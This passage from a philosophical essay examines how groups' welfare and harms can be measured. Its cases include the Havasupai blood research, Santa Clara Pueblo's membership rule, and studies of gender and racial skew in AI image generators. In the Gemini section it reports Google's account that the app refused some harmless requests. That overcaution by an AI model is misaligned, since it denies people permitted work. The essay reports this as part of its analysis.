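Measuring each group's good by its members' average welfare doesn't solve the problem. If one member gains 10, that adds an extra 1 in a group of ten people and about 0.015 in a tribe of 650, so the same gain counts for more when the person belongs to a small group than when they belong to a large one.

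A defender of group value can reply that a group's good consists of something other than its members' welfare, perhaps the survival of a language or the independence of a government. Curing a member's illness would then add nothing to the group's good, and the doctor could ignore how many groups her patients belong to. This reply answers the objection, but if survival matters independently of members' welfare, it could justify some sacrifice of that welfare even if no member, present or future, benefited. Defenders could avoid this by giving survival very little weight, but then it would seldom affect a decision.

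Raz and Hartney can count the shared good as part of each member's welfare. Someone who belongs to three communities may then have more at stake in cultural policy, just as someone with three illnesses has more at stake in health policy, but each of her interests counts once. This is the simplest reply, but it requires giving up the remainder thesis.

Haksar (1998) suggests another solution in *Collective rights and the value of groups*. He distinguishes things that are good in themselves from beings that are ends in themselves, which we may not replace even if doing so would produce more good. He thinks that only something with its own consciousness can be an end in itself in the primary sense, so groups probably do not qualify, although they can have rights that do not reduce to individual rights. Since a right need not be a quantity in a sum, the Tribe's right to be asked could limit what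 researchers do without making a Havasupai patient's pain count for more than anyone else's. Membership could still bring an advantage, because someone who belongs to three organised bodies has three that can object on her behalf.

The same problem arose in the lawsuits. The Tribe's demand for $50 million included compensation for members it represented, while Tilousi and the others were demanding money for their own distress. A court that granted both demands in full could have compensated some of the same suffering twice. Dismissing the claims the Tribe had brought on its members' behalf removed this overlap, and the Tribe then had to show its own losses.

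### Who can consent for a group?

American research rules developed around the consent of individuals. The main federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, do not cover samples from which researchers have removed all identifying details. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that removing these details reduces the risk to donors but can leave a group exposed if the samples still carry its name. A tube labelled "Havasupai" does not identify the donor, but a paper based on the blood can stigmatise the tribe. Under the Common Rule, ethics committees also should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research.

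Some tribes made their own rules. The Navajo Nation had imposed a moratorium on genetic research even before the Havasupai learned what had happened to their blood, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*. *Population genomics and research ethics with socially identifiable groups* (2007) called for changes to the federal guidelines, with Native American groups particularly in mind. The current Common Rule leaves in force any tribal laws that give research subjects further protection, but whether the federal rules should protect groups themselves is still in dispute. *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2025) argues that three aspects of the Common Rule need reconsideration, including how ethics committees assess risks and benefits.

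Many researchers now consult the communities they study. Natri (2024), in *Toward Justice and Community Empowerment in Genomics Studies on Sensitive Traits*, explains that this matters because the benefits of a genetic study may be speculative or take many years, while stigma can begin as soon as the study appears. Hausman's *Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* (2008) is more cautious. It separates harms caused by the research process from harms caused by its results, and argues that consultation is justified for some harms to groups but not for others. It also warns that consultation can itself do harm. Hausman also doubts that ethics committees should regulate risks to third parties, since they would duplicate other oversight and delay research.

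The Havasupai council could have told Markow that schizophrenia and inbreeding were taboo subjects and refused permission to study them. Group consent can work where a group has an organised body like this, although a council may not speak for every member, as the Santa Clara Pueblo's dispute over membership shows. The speakers of a language usually have no such body. Researchers can consult some of them, but those people may have no authority to agree for the rest.

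Nobody can consent to research on behalf of a racial category, but checking whether comparisons between groups are scientifically valid protects people in every group without such consent. The Hastings Center's *New Report Makes Recommendations on Controversial Genetics Research* describes a working group's call for stricter standards in genetic research on sensitive characteristics such as intelligence, income and criminalised behaviour. The working group was most concerned about studies that compare racial or ethnic groups on such characteristics, and all its members seriously doubted that these comparisons are scientifically valid today.

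## Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez: who belongs and who speaks for the group

A tribal council can protect members from outsiders, as the Havasupai council tried to do, but it can also decide who counts as a member. In 1939 the council of Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in northern New Mexico, passed a rule that when a member married a non-member, their children belonged to the tribe if the father was the member, but not if the mother was.

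Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo, married a Navajo man, Myles Martinez, in 1941, and they brought up their children at the Pueblo. In *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico found that their daughter Audrey spoke Tewa, the traditional language, took part in religious ceremonies and was for practical purposes a Santa Clara Indian. But she could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or receive the use of tribal land. She could not inherit her mother's home and would have no right to stay at the Pueblo after her mother died. Meanwhile, some children of male members were members themselves, though they had grown up far away and knew no Tewa.

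An unwritten rule covered children born outside marriage, so whether a child belonged depended on both the parent's sex and the parents' marriage:

| Parent who was a member | Parents married | Parents unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Father | Child belonged | Child did not belong |
| Mother | Child did not belong | Child belonged |

Before 1939 the council considered each case separately. It adopted the written rule after a sudden increase in mixed marriages strained the Pueblo's resources. The judge also found that family name and residence had traditionally followed the male line.

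Martinez first asked the Pueblo to recognise Audrey in 1946. Her representative on the council later refused to raise the matter, so she got special permission from the governor to address the council herself. She formed a committee with other women in her position, and they persuaded the Pueblo to hold a special meeting of all its members. When none of this worked, she and Audrey sued.

### What the Supreme Court decided

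The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 forbids tribes from denying anyone within their jurisdiction the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge held that the Pueblo's membership rule did not violate the act, and an appeals court held that it did. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo by seven votes to one, without deciding whether the rule was unlawful discrimination.

The justices held that the tribe had immunity from suit, as other governments traditionally do, and that Congress had not clearly removed it. The governor had no such immunity. But the majority concluded that the act did not let people sue tribal officials in federal court either, except to challenge their own detention. They thought lawsuits like this one would interfere with tribal self-government, but that Congress could authorise them.

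The majority said people could still take complaints to tribal courts and councils. Justice White replied in dissent that at Santa Clara the same council made the laws and judged complaints about them. Martinez would have had to ask the council to strike down a rule it enforced.

The trial judge thought that the people of Santa Clara should decide which of their traditions to keep, since they had to live with the results. This is a strong argument against letting outsiders decide, but the dispute was about who the people of Santa Clara were. Audrey also had to live with the rule, which denied her a vote on whether to change it.

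### The Pueblo changes its rule

In 2012, members voted overwhelmingly to change the policy, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025) records that the Pueblo repealed the 1939 rule in December 2014, 68 years after Martinez first asked it to recognise her daughter.

Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026), a child with one member parent, whether mother or father, may now join if a majority of the council approves. People born before the repeal go through a longer procedure. The council asks how well they speak Tewa, whether they have lived at the Pueblo and whether they have ever disobeyed it. If it accepts an adult, she becomes a conditional member for up to two years, usually without a vote or a right to land, and must then ask for full membership. The council need not give reasons for its decisions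 on applications, and no court can review them. If the old rule also excluded an applicant's mother, the applicant must first apply on her behalf, even if the mother is dead.

### Both averages rise and nobody gains

As in the earlier census office example, moving one person from one group to another can raise both groups' averages. Suppose group A has members at welfare levels 5, 6, 7 and 8, and group B has members at 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the person at 5 moves from A to B and everyone's welfare stays the same, A's average rises from 6.5 to 7 and B's rises from 2.5 to 3.

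| | Levels before | Average before | Levels after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.5 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| Group B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

Both averages rise by half a point, but the average of all eight people is still 4.5. In general, if a person at level x leaves a group of n people with average a and joins a group of m people with average b, the two averages change by

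(a − x)/(n − 1) and (x − b)/(m + 1)

Both changes are positive whenever x is between b and a.

Using medians does not help, because both medians also rise by half a point. Changing the scale would not help either, because each group's new distribution stochastically dominates its old one.

Tribes sometimes change who counts as a member. In 2016 members of Isleta Pueblo, also in New Mexico, voted 775 to 554 to lower the share of Isleta ancestry required for membership from a half to a quarter, according to unofficial results in *Isleta Pueblo set to change blood quantum standard after vote* (2016). Turtle Talk's *Update in Alto v. Salazar (San Pasqual Disenrollment Challenge)* includes a headline about the Pala Band, a Californian tribe, removing 15% of its members. A council that removed its worst-off members would raise the tribe's average welfare even if removal left those people worse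 off.

Admitting people can have the opposite effect. At the time of the lawsuit, Santa Clara had about 1,350 members, and between 150 and 200 non-members lived on its land. Suppose the members' average welfare was 6, 150 non-members were at 4, and membership would raise each of them to 5 by giving them a secure home. If existing members lost nothing, admitting all 150 would benefit them and harm nobody. But the members' average would fall from 6 to 5.9. Someone who judged the council by that average would advise it to keep the non-members out.

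### Comparing a group with its earlier self

We can find out whether admission helped people by following the same 1,500, whether or not they were members at the start. Their average rises from 5.8 to 5.9. The fall from 6 to 5.9 is also correct, but it compares the members before the change with a larger set of members afterwards. A researcher who publishes only the fall should say how much of it comes from the change in who counts as a member.

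Santa Clara Pueblo has existed for more than 600 years, but most adults who were members in 1939 are now dead. Someone who says that the Pueblo is better off now than it was then is comparing two largely different sets of people. The claim still makes sense, because a council, a territory and a community connect them, but it does not imply that any particular person's life improved.

The summary thesis can allow for all this, but it has to take the list of members as given. Even if we knew everyone's welfare and had agreed to use averages, we would still have to decide whether Audrey's welfare counted towards the Pueblo's.

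### A burden on some members

A policy can serve a group as its leaders see it while burdening some of the people in it. The trial judge thought membership rules protected the Pueblo's culture and economic survival. The burden of the 1939 rule fell mostly on women who had married outsiders, and on their children.

Suppose that 1,200 members each gained 0.1 units of welfare because fewer people shared the land, while 30 mothers and 150 excluded children each lost 1. The members' total welfare would rise by 90, a gain of 120 minus the mothers' loss of 30. With the children included, the total would fall by 60. The council could truthfully say that the rule benefited the members, because the rule had excluded most of the people it harmed from membership.

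Separate averages for men and women might not show the burden either, because most women had not married outsiders. Auditing an algorithm separately by race and by sex can miss harm to Black women in the same way.

### Okin on women and group rights

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that protections for a culture can reinforce men's power over women within it. Laws on marriage and divorce are often central to a religious group's identity and also shape women's lives. One of her examples was a 73-year-old Indian Muslim whose husband, a successful lawyer, had divorced her after 40 years. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected to the Hindu majority interfering in their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that, in Okin's account, overturned the judgment. This concession to Muslims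 as a group therefore harmed divorced Muslim women.

Okin did not want to abolish minority cultures. She thought anyone claiming rights for a group should make sure its women had been consulted, and that a group seeking official recognition should at least give men and women equal rights in marriage and divorce. Spinner-Halev, in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, describes a related worry that rights meant for a group often go in practice to its leaders, who are often men with traditional views.

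Her critics mainly objected that she treated cultures as uniform. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, accuses her of "monolithic" descriptions of minorities. Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, points out that both men and women in a minority may feel oppressed, and that reducing discrimination against the whole group may help the fight against norms that harm women. Reitman (2005), in *Multiculturalism and feminism*, therefore prefers to examine particular practices instead of judging whole cultures. This objection hardly applies to Martinez's complaint, which concerned one rule and came from women of the Pueblo.

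Okin's position is harder to defend when women say they are content. She wrote in *Susan Okin Responds* that Orthodox Jewish women who thought they had equal dignity with men would be "seriously deluded". She also thought it was especially important to listen to younger women, because older women often defend customs that have given them status. People can get used to bad treatment, as Sen thought people in Bihar had got used to illness. But if we accept women's complaints and explain away their satisfaction, consulting them can never show that we were wrong about their culture.

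### Kukathas on the freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, by contrast, denies in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) that cultural groups have rights of their own. He argues that individuals have a right to live with others on terms they accept, so the state should leave their communities alone, even those that treat members unequally, as long as anyone may leave.

The main objection is that members can lose too much by leaving for it to be a real choice. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's present rules, a member needs the council's approval to give up her membership. She then has 30 days to leave her home on Pueblo land, loses her right to farm there and can never rejoin. The Pueblo adopted these terms in 2015, so they did not apply to Martinez during the lawsuit. But she too would have had to give up the life she wanted to pass on to her children.

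Kukathas can reply that a choice may be free even when it means giving up a lot. That is true, but a woman who stays has not necessarily accepted every rule. Okin cites the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that how easily people can leave affects how much power they have if they stay. If a husband can leave a marriage easily and his wife cannot, she has less influence over what they do together. Likewise, a council has less reason to listen to members who would lose too much by leaving.

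Freedom to leave did not help Audrey, who wanted to be admitted. On Kukathas's view, the members' freedom of association includes the freedom to refuse her. His defenders can point out that the Pueblo eventually changed the rule without a court order. This is good evidence that communities can reform from within, although the change came too late to help anyone who died before it.

### Shachar on dividing authority

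The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar does not want women to have to choose between their culture and their rights. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) she proposes dividing authority over a single area of law between the group and the state. A religious community might decide who is married, for example, while the state decides how a divorcing couple divide their property. At certain points, a member whom one authority had failed could turn to the other. Group leaders would then have a reason to treat women better, since they would otherwise lose influence over them.

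Santa Clara already had a limited division of this kind. In 1968 Julia and Myles Martinez obtained census numbers for their children from the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that deals with tribes. The children then received federal medical and educational benefits, although the Pueblo did not recognise them as members. A further division might have let the council decide membership while another authority decided who could inherit a home.

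However, some kinds of authority are hard to separate. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico found that control over resources helped the Pueblo maintain its cultural autonomy. If an outside authority could assign homes on communal land to people the council had excluded, the council would still control the membership list, but membership would matter much less. Shachar's proposal is therefore more promising for a couple's savings than for a tribe's land.

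### Asking a group's representatives

Santa Clara's council was the natural body to ask how the Pueblo was faring in 1975. It had six officers and eight representatives, who by custom spoke for the Pueblo's factions, and religious leaders nominated the candidates. Asking all fourteen would have helped average out their individual quirks, but not any bias they shared. All of them belonged to the Pueblo, so none had been excluded from membership as Audrey had, and Martinez's representative would not raise her case.

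A tribal council may have the authority to sign an agreement for the tribe but not be a good source on how its members' lives are going. It can say what the tribe owns, which policies it has adopted and whether it consents to a study. To learn about welfare, a researcher also needs to ask individuals, including those who live in the community but are not official members. Okin recommends talking independently with a group's women whenever its spokesmen claim rights on its behalf, and the same advice applies to any part of a group that a policy might burden.

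Even private interviews may not produce frank answers. At Santa Clara, conditional members need the council's approval to become full members, and their applications had to say whether they had ever disobeyed it. These members have good reason to tell an interviewer that the council is doing well. Even if a researcher promised not to name them, a few details about someone's family might identify her in a community of little more than a thousand people.

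## Image systems and representational harm

Julia Martinez's daughter lost things she could name, such as a vote and a secure home. People may also suffer from how others picture their group, even when nobody takes anything from them. Researchers who study AI often distinguish these two kinds of harm, following a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, *The Problem With Bias*. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies opportunities or resources to members of a group, as when a bank's algorithm refuses them loans. A representational harm comes from how a system portrays, labels or omits a social group. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, explain that such portrayals affect what people believe about a group, and therefore its standing in society.

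A decision can cause representational harm without denying anyone a resource. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) imagine an algorithm that rates someone as a credit risk but still approves her loan. She may wrongly come to think less of herself because of the rating.

### Four harms in image tagging

Image-tagging software labels photographs with words such as "dog" or "street". People use the tags to search their photos, and blind people use them to find out what a picture shows. Katzman and colleagues identify four representational harms that such software can cause:

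| Harm | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treats a group's boundaries as natural and fixed | It sorts every face into one of two genders |
| Stereotyping | Repeats an overgeneralised belief about a group | It tags female doctors as nurses |
| Demeaning | Suggests that members deserve less respect | Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas" |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or things tied to its identity | It does not apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs |

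The hijab example is hypothetical, but the others describe real systems.

Correct tags can also do harm. Some software tends to tag men with their professions and women with their appearance. Even if every tag is accurate, the pattern suggests that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women.

The remedies can conflict. If a developer removes all tags that mention gender to avoid reifying it, the software might describe a march of women demanding the vote as "people", "walking" and "street", which leaves out why they were marching. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends partly on who will use the tags. Developers of a social media site might remove risky tags, while developers of a tool for blind people might decide that omissions are worse than occasional errors.

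Software that labels someone a man or a woman without asking also denies that person the chance to say who they are. Katzman and colleagues treat this as a harm to an individual, but say that the four harms in the table are "not harms to specific individuals", because they concern a group's standing and so affect all its members.

### A fault in the distribution

One photograph is enough to show that the tag "gorillas" is wrong. But if someone asks an image generator for an engineer and gets a picture of a man, nothing is wrong with that picture, since many engineers are men. The fault appears only if the generator keeps drawing men when asked for engineers.

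Suppose that 30% of a country's engineers are women. A generator that picked engineers at random would draw five men in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so we could infer little from that result. It would draw 20 men in a row less than 0.1% of the time (0.7²⁰).

A generator can produce this pattern even if each picture is a reasonable guess. If 70% of engineers are men, the best guess about any one engineer is that the engineer is a man, so a generator that always made the best guess would draw only men. Language models can lose variety in a similar way when they answer as members of a group.

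Katzman and colleagues describe five ways of measuring representational harm. Besides comparing distributions, researchers can search for offensive tags, compare the software's accuracy for different groups, alter one feature of a picture to see whether the tags change, or examine how the software represents pictures internally. Each method can reveal something about each of the four harms, so no single method is definitive. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, by Laird, Barocas and colleagues, therefore proposes several techniques for each type of harm it measures. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models. They often could not use the publicly available tools for measuring these harms, sometimes because the tools did not measure what they needed to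 know.

### What image generators draw

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, prompted 13 commercial image generators for pictures of people in 75 jobs, without mentioning gender. Contreras then used an AI model to label whether each of the 965 pictures showed a man. The model's labels matched a human rater's on 135 of the 140 pictures the rater checked.

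| Type of job | Men among American workers | Men among workers worldwide | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators exaggerate stereotypes, and writes that they drew too few men in stereotypically female jobs. But his averages show that in all three types of job, men appeared more often in the pictures than in the workforce. In stereotypically female jobs, the generators slightly weakened the stereotype, though the difference could be due to chance.

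The study has other weaknesses. Contreras works for the firm that makes the test, he used language models to gather the workforce figures, and each generator drew at most 25 pictures for each type of job. The differences between some generators are still too large to dismiss:

| Generator | Men in stereotypically male jobs | Men in stereotypically female jobs | Men in all jobs | Exaggeration of the American imbalance |
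|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway's Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | 46.7% | 44% |
| Google's Imagen 4 Fast | 88% | 24% | 57.3% | 1% |
| Amazon's Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% | 48.6% | −59% |

The last column compares how far the pictures and the workforce are from an even split. In stereotypically male jobs, Gen-4's pictures are 46 points from 50% and the workforce is 31.1 points away. Gen-4 therefore exaggerates the imbalance by 46/31.1 − 1, or 48%. The figure for stereotypically female jobs is 40%, and the average of the two is 44%.

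Averages can also hide faults in image systems. Gen-4 drew nearly equal numbers of men and women overall, but this was because it drew almost only men in some jobs and almost only women in others. Imagen 4 Fast's average score was close to zero because it exaggerated the gender imbalance in male-dominated jobs by 22% and understated it in female-dominated jobs by 21%.

Studies from 2026 also found large imbalances. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Women make up 47.1% of American workers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts every occupation equally however many people work in it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and four versions of Stable Diffusion drew construction workers only as men.

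Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested prompts that mention no job, such as "a person" and "someone". Software classified 93.7% of the people drawn by Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women and 70.6% of those drawn by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone". In the two systems' pictures combined, 61.5% of the people were women, a milder imbalance than users of either system would see.

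### Choosing a benchmark

A researcher has to decide what the pictures should have looked like before she can call any of these results biased. She might compare a group's share of the pictures with its share of the people who do the job, its share of the population, or an equal share for every group.

These benchmarks can lead to opposite conclusions. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that 35% of the nurses GPT-image-1 drew were men. That is too few if men and women should appear equally often, but it is nearly three times men's share of American registered nurses, which is 12.7% according to the employment figures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*. The 35% figure comes from only 20 pictures, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 21 points.

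*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two generators with employment figures from Finland:

| Women's share of Finnish workers | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's pictures match the workforce in every row, but they are close to an even split between women and men only in the middle row. DALL·E 3's pictures are far from both benchmarks in most rows. In the first row, they are close to an even split, but women's share of the pictures is only about half their share of those jobs.

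*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested 50 pictures of each profession against an even split of men and women. A generator passes such a test if it draws between 18 and 32 women. A generator that matched the share of women in the American nursing workforce would fail, because about 44 of its 50 nurses would be women.

Population shares and equal shares are almost the same for men and women, but they can differ greatly for ethnic groups. Suppose one of a country's four ethnic groups makes up 12% of the population and 5% of the engineers. If the group appears in 10% of the pictures of engineers, it has twice its share of the profession, slightly less than its share of the population, and less than half the 25% that an equal share would give it. A researcher also has to decide whether to use the population of the user's country or of the whole world.

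Some results hold whether the comparison is with the American population or the world's. Balestri's software classified about 96% of the people drawn by both systems as white, far above white people's share of either population. Such software can mislabel people, but it would have to be wrong very often to explain a gap that large.

In other cases, the right benchmark depends on the purpose of the pictures. Someone illustrating a report on today's workforce has good reason to match its makeup. A school that wants girls to consider engineering has good reason to show a higher proportion of women than the profession has now. Matching the workforce may also help preserve the effects of past discrimination. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a generator is biased even if they agree about what its pictures show.

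### Google's pause

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. Within three weeks, Google had stopped the app from drawing people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many complained the app seemed to refuse to draw white people. Elon Musk was among the critics who called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

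Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had adjusted the app to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But it had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The app had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

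Google had tried to correct a fault in the distribution of Gemini's pictures, but a single historical picture can be wrong by itself. A picture of Black Nazi soldiers gives a false impression of who fought for Hitler, whereas a picture of a Black football player is not a mistake, whatever the other pictures show. Different groups could also object to the same feature, since White users could complain that Gemini had erased them and Black people could find it demeaning to be shown as Nazis.

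Attempts to correct the distribution can still go too far. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that all the chief executives Google's Imagen 4 drew from ordinary prompts were white. When the researchers changed the prompts to reduce stereotyping, none were white. Each prompt produced only about ten pictures, but chance is unlikely to explain such a complete reversal. FLUX.1, another generator, also drew only white chief executives from the ordinary prompts, but 60% were still white with the changed prompts.

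### Who is injured?

A skewed set of pictures may seem to injure a group and not individuals, because no single picture is at fault. But a loaded die is similar. No single six proves that the die is loaded, and the fault lies in the long run of rolls, yet the people who lose money are individual players. We therefore have to ask separately who is injured by a skewed distribution. There are at least four possible answers:

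- Individuals are injured if other people later treat them worse because of the pictures.
- Individuals are injured if they see the pictures and feel demeaned.
- Every member is injured because the pictures lower the standing that members have in society.
- The group itself is injured, apart from its members.

The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* that American courts should read the constitutional guarantee of equal protection as concerning status-harm, his term for the effect of a government practice on a group's status. He rejected the view that equality only requires treating like cases alike, an approach that can leave a group disadvantaged. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young agrees that we have to think about groups to understand unequal status, but objects that Fiss treats them as too natural and fixed, the mistake Katzman and colleagues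 call reifying.

In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains how an attack on a group can injure each member. He defends laws against group defamation (published attacks on a whole group) because he thinks they protect people's dignity, meaning their equal standing in society, rather than their feelings. He argues that everyone should be able to live assured that others will treat them as equals, and that public displays of hatred undermine that assurance. His argument fits demeaning pictures better than it fits a set of pictures with too many male engineers, because such a set does not imply that women are unfit to live as equals.

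### Pictures that no member sees

To test the four answers, suppose that a company illustrates its handbook with a generator that always draws members of one ethnic group as servants. No member of the group ever sees the handbook or hears about it. We can imagine three versions of what happens next:

| Who might be injured | Managers read it and reject applicants from the group | Readers think less of the group but never deal with its members | Nobody reads it |
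|---|---|---|---|
| Members whom others treat worse | Injured | Not injured | Not injured |
| Members who feel demeaned by the pictures | Not injured | Not injured | Not injured |
| Every member, through lower standing | Injured | Injured | Not injured |
| The group itself | Injured | Injured | Perhaps injured |

Hurt feelings can't be the whole explanation, because the rejected applicants lost something without ever seeing the pictures. Worse treatment explains that loss, but if it were the whole explanation, nothing bad would have happened to anyone in the second version.

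Whether members lose anything in the second version depends on what welfare is, as it did for the Havasupai donors before they learned about the schizophrenia research. A member who wants other people's respect is worse off if welfare consists of getting what one wants, but not if it consists of pleasant experience. An objective-list theorist could also count social standing as part of welfare. Waldron's idea of assurance also implies a loss, because the members have less reason to be sure that others will treat them as equals, even though they still feel sure.

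We need a case where a group's standing falls but its members' standing does not. Suppose an image generator asked for great poets never draws one from a certain people. Foreigners come to think less of that people's literature but no less of any of its members, and no living member would have cared. If this is bad, it may be because the group has been harmed. But it could also be bad because the pictures give a false idea of literary history, or because they are unfair to the dead poets, who were individuals. The example therefore gives little support to the view that a group can be harmed when none of its members is.

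### Behaviour, beliefs and speech acts

Chien and Danks object to the way most researchers define representational harm. They reviewed earlier work and found that nearly every type of harm in it consisted of observable behaviour, such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence. They think such behaviour is evidence of a harm, not the harm itself, and that researchers who look only at behaviour leave out what people experience. These researchers also tend to assume that people believe the stereotypes they see, although people can think critically and draw on their own experience. An unfavourable portrayal may also be acceptable. For example, software that depicts less educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy accurately, which could help a government design better policies.

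One proposal is to include changes in how people think and feel that could harm an individual. For example, a man might stop considering nursing as a career, or a woman might become anxious about confirming a stereotype. Psychologists already have questionnaires for measuring stress, social anxiety and regret about decisions.

Chien and Danks add that an effect can be tiny for each person and large for the group. Suppose pictures of male engineers lower the chance that a young woman will apply to study engineering from 10% to 9.9%. Among 100,000 women, that means about 100 fewer applicants. Nobody could identify the women who would otherwise have applied, but they are still individuals who missed an opportunity, so the example is compatible with the summary thesis.

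The definition seems right for a woman who gives up on a career, because the change in her thinking affects her own life. It is less clear for the readers of the handbook. Their opinion of the group has changed in a way that could lead to harm, but if they never act on it, we can't tell from the definition whether anyone has been harmed or only put at risk.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what a system's output does using the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which distinguishes the words someone utters, the purpose of uttering them, and the effects. When someone says "Can you pass the salt?", the purpose is to make a request, and the effect may be that someone passes the salt. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence about gay men may have the function of stereotyping them and the effect of entrenching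 a social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power and status than others. Corvi and colleagues identify representational harm with this entrenchment. They think it happens as soon as the system produces the sentence, though people may also feel hurt or change their beliefs later.

On this account, the handbook could be harmful even if no member ever saw it. But Corvi and colleagues also say that a system's output gets its meaning from the people who interpret it, because the system has no intentions of its own. If nobody opens the handbook, nobody interprets the pictures, so it is hard to see how they could entrench anything.

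The account also does not yet explain what is wrong with a generator that draws only male engineers, because it concerns particular outputs, and one picture of a male engineer doesn't stereotype anyone. Corvi and colleagues believe they could extend their approach to images and distributions of outputs, but leave this for later work.

### Can there be a harm without a loss?

Someone who accepts value individualism will object that nobody has been harmed if no individual loses anything. Robert Goodin's test supports the objection, since it implies that a change that makes a society worse off must make at least one member worse off.

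One reply is that the members have lost standing. Another is that they face a greater risk of bad treatment, even if nobody ends up treating them badly. Someone who gives either reply accepts the objector's principle and claims to have found a loss to individuals. The appeal to risk is plausible when readers of the handbook might hire members of the group, but it fails if those readers will never deal with the members.

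A third reply is that people can be wronged without being harmed. If a man insults his colleague behind her back, he treats her disrespectfully even if her life goes no worse as a result. A company that knowingly publishes demeaning pictures might wrong people in the same way. This is a good reason to criticise the company, but it doesn't show that anyone's welfare has fallen, so it doesn't help us compare the welfare of groups.

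The remaining reply is that the group has lost something and that this loss matters in itself. Accepting this reply means rejecting Goodin's test. The other replies explain most of what seems wrong with the handbook and don't require us to reject the test.

### Comparing the injuries of two groups

Counting pictures is a poor way to compare how badly two groups have been harmed. Men made up 6.3% of the people Gemini drew in Balestri's study, about 44 points below their share of the population. None of the 1,600 people were classified as Black, about 12 points below Black people's share of the American population. Men have the larger shortfall in percentage points, but Black people have the larger one in proportion, because all of their expected appearances are missing, compared with about 87% of men's. Neither figure measures welfare. Men, for example, may lose little from these pictures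 if they are prominent almost everywhere else.

If the injury is worse treatment, researchers can compare lost jobs or lower pay, although it would be hard to tell how much of the loss the pictures caused. If the injury is feeling demeaned, they can use questionnaires, but they would have to check that the answers mean the same thing in both groups. People who are used to contempt may report less distress, just as people in Bihar reported less illness.

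Lower standing is harder to measure. Even with a good measure, researchers would still have to choose how to summarize each group's losses, because average losses and total losses can rank two groups of different sizes differently.

Corvi and colleagues suggest that entrenching a hierarchy of race or gender may be more serious than entrenching one among supporters of sports teams, because people usually choose their team and its supporters have not suffered a long history of lost power and opportunities. This seems right, but it does not help us compare a stereotype about women with one about Black people. Some people also belong to both groups.

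If the injury belongs to the group itself, we could know everything about its members' welfare and still not know how large the injury is. Someone who believed in such injuries would need another way to compare them, and would have to decide whether a nation of 50 million can lose more than a tribe of 650. Neither Fiss's idea of status-harm nor Corvi and colleagues' idea of entrenchment provides a unit for comparing them.

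## Language models answering as members of a group

Comparing the welfare of two groups usually means asking many people about their lives, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers and firms now ask language models to answer as members of a group, such as blind people or Black women. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different levels of skill judged Canada's national AI strategy. Gallup, which runs the survey behind the World Happiness Report, is developing simulated respondents with a firm called Simile. Gallup says early results for the general population were close enough to real answers to justify continuing.

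### Answering as outsiders imagine

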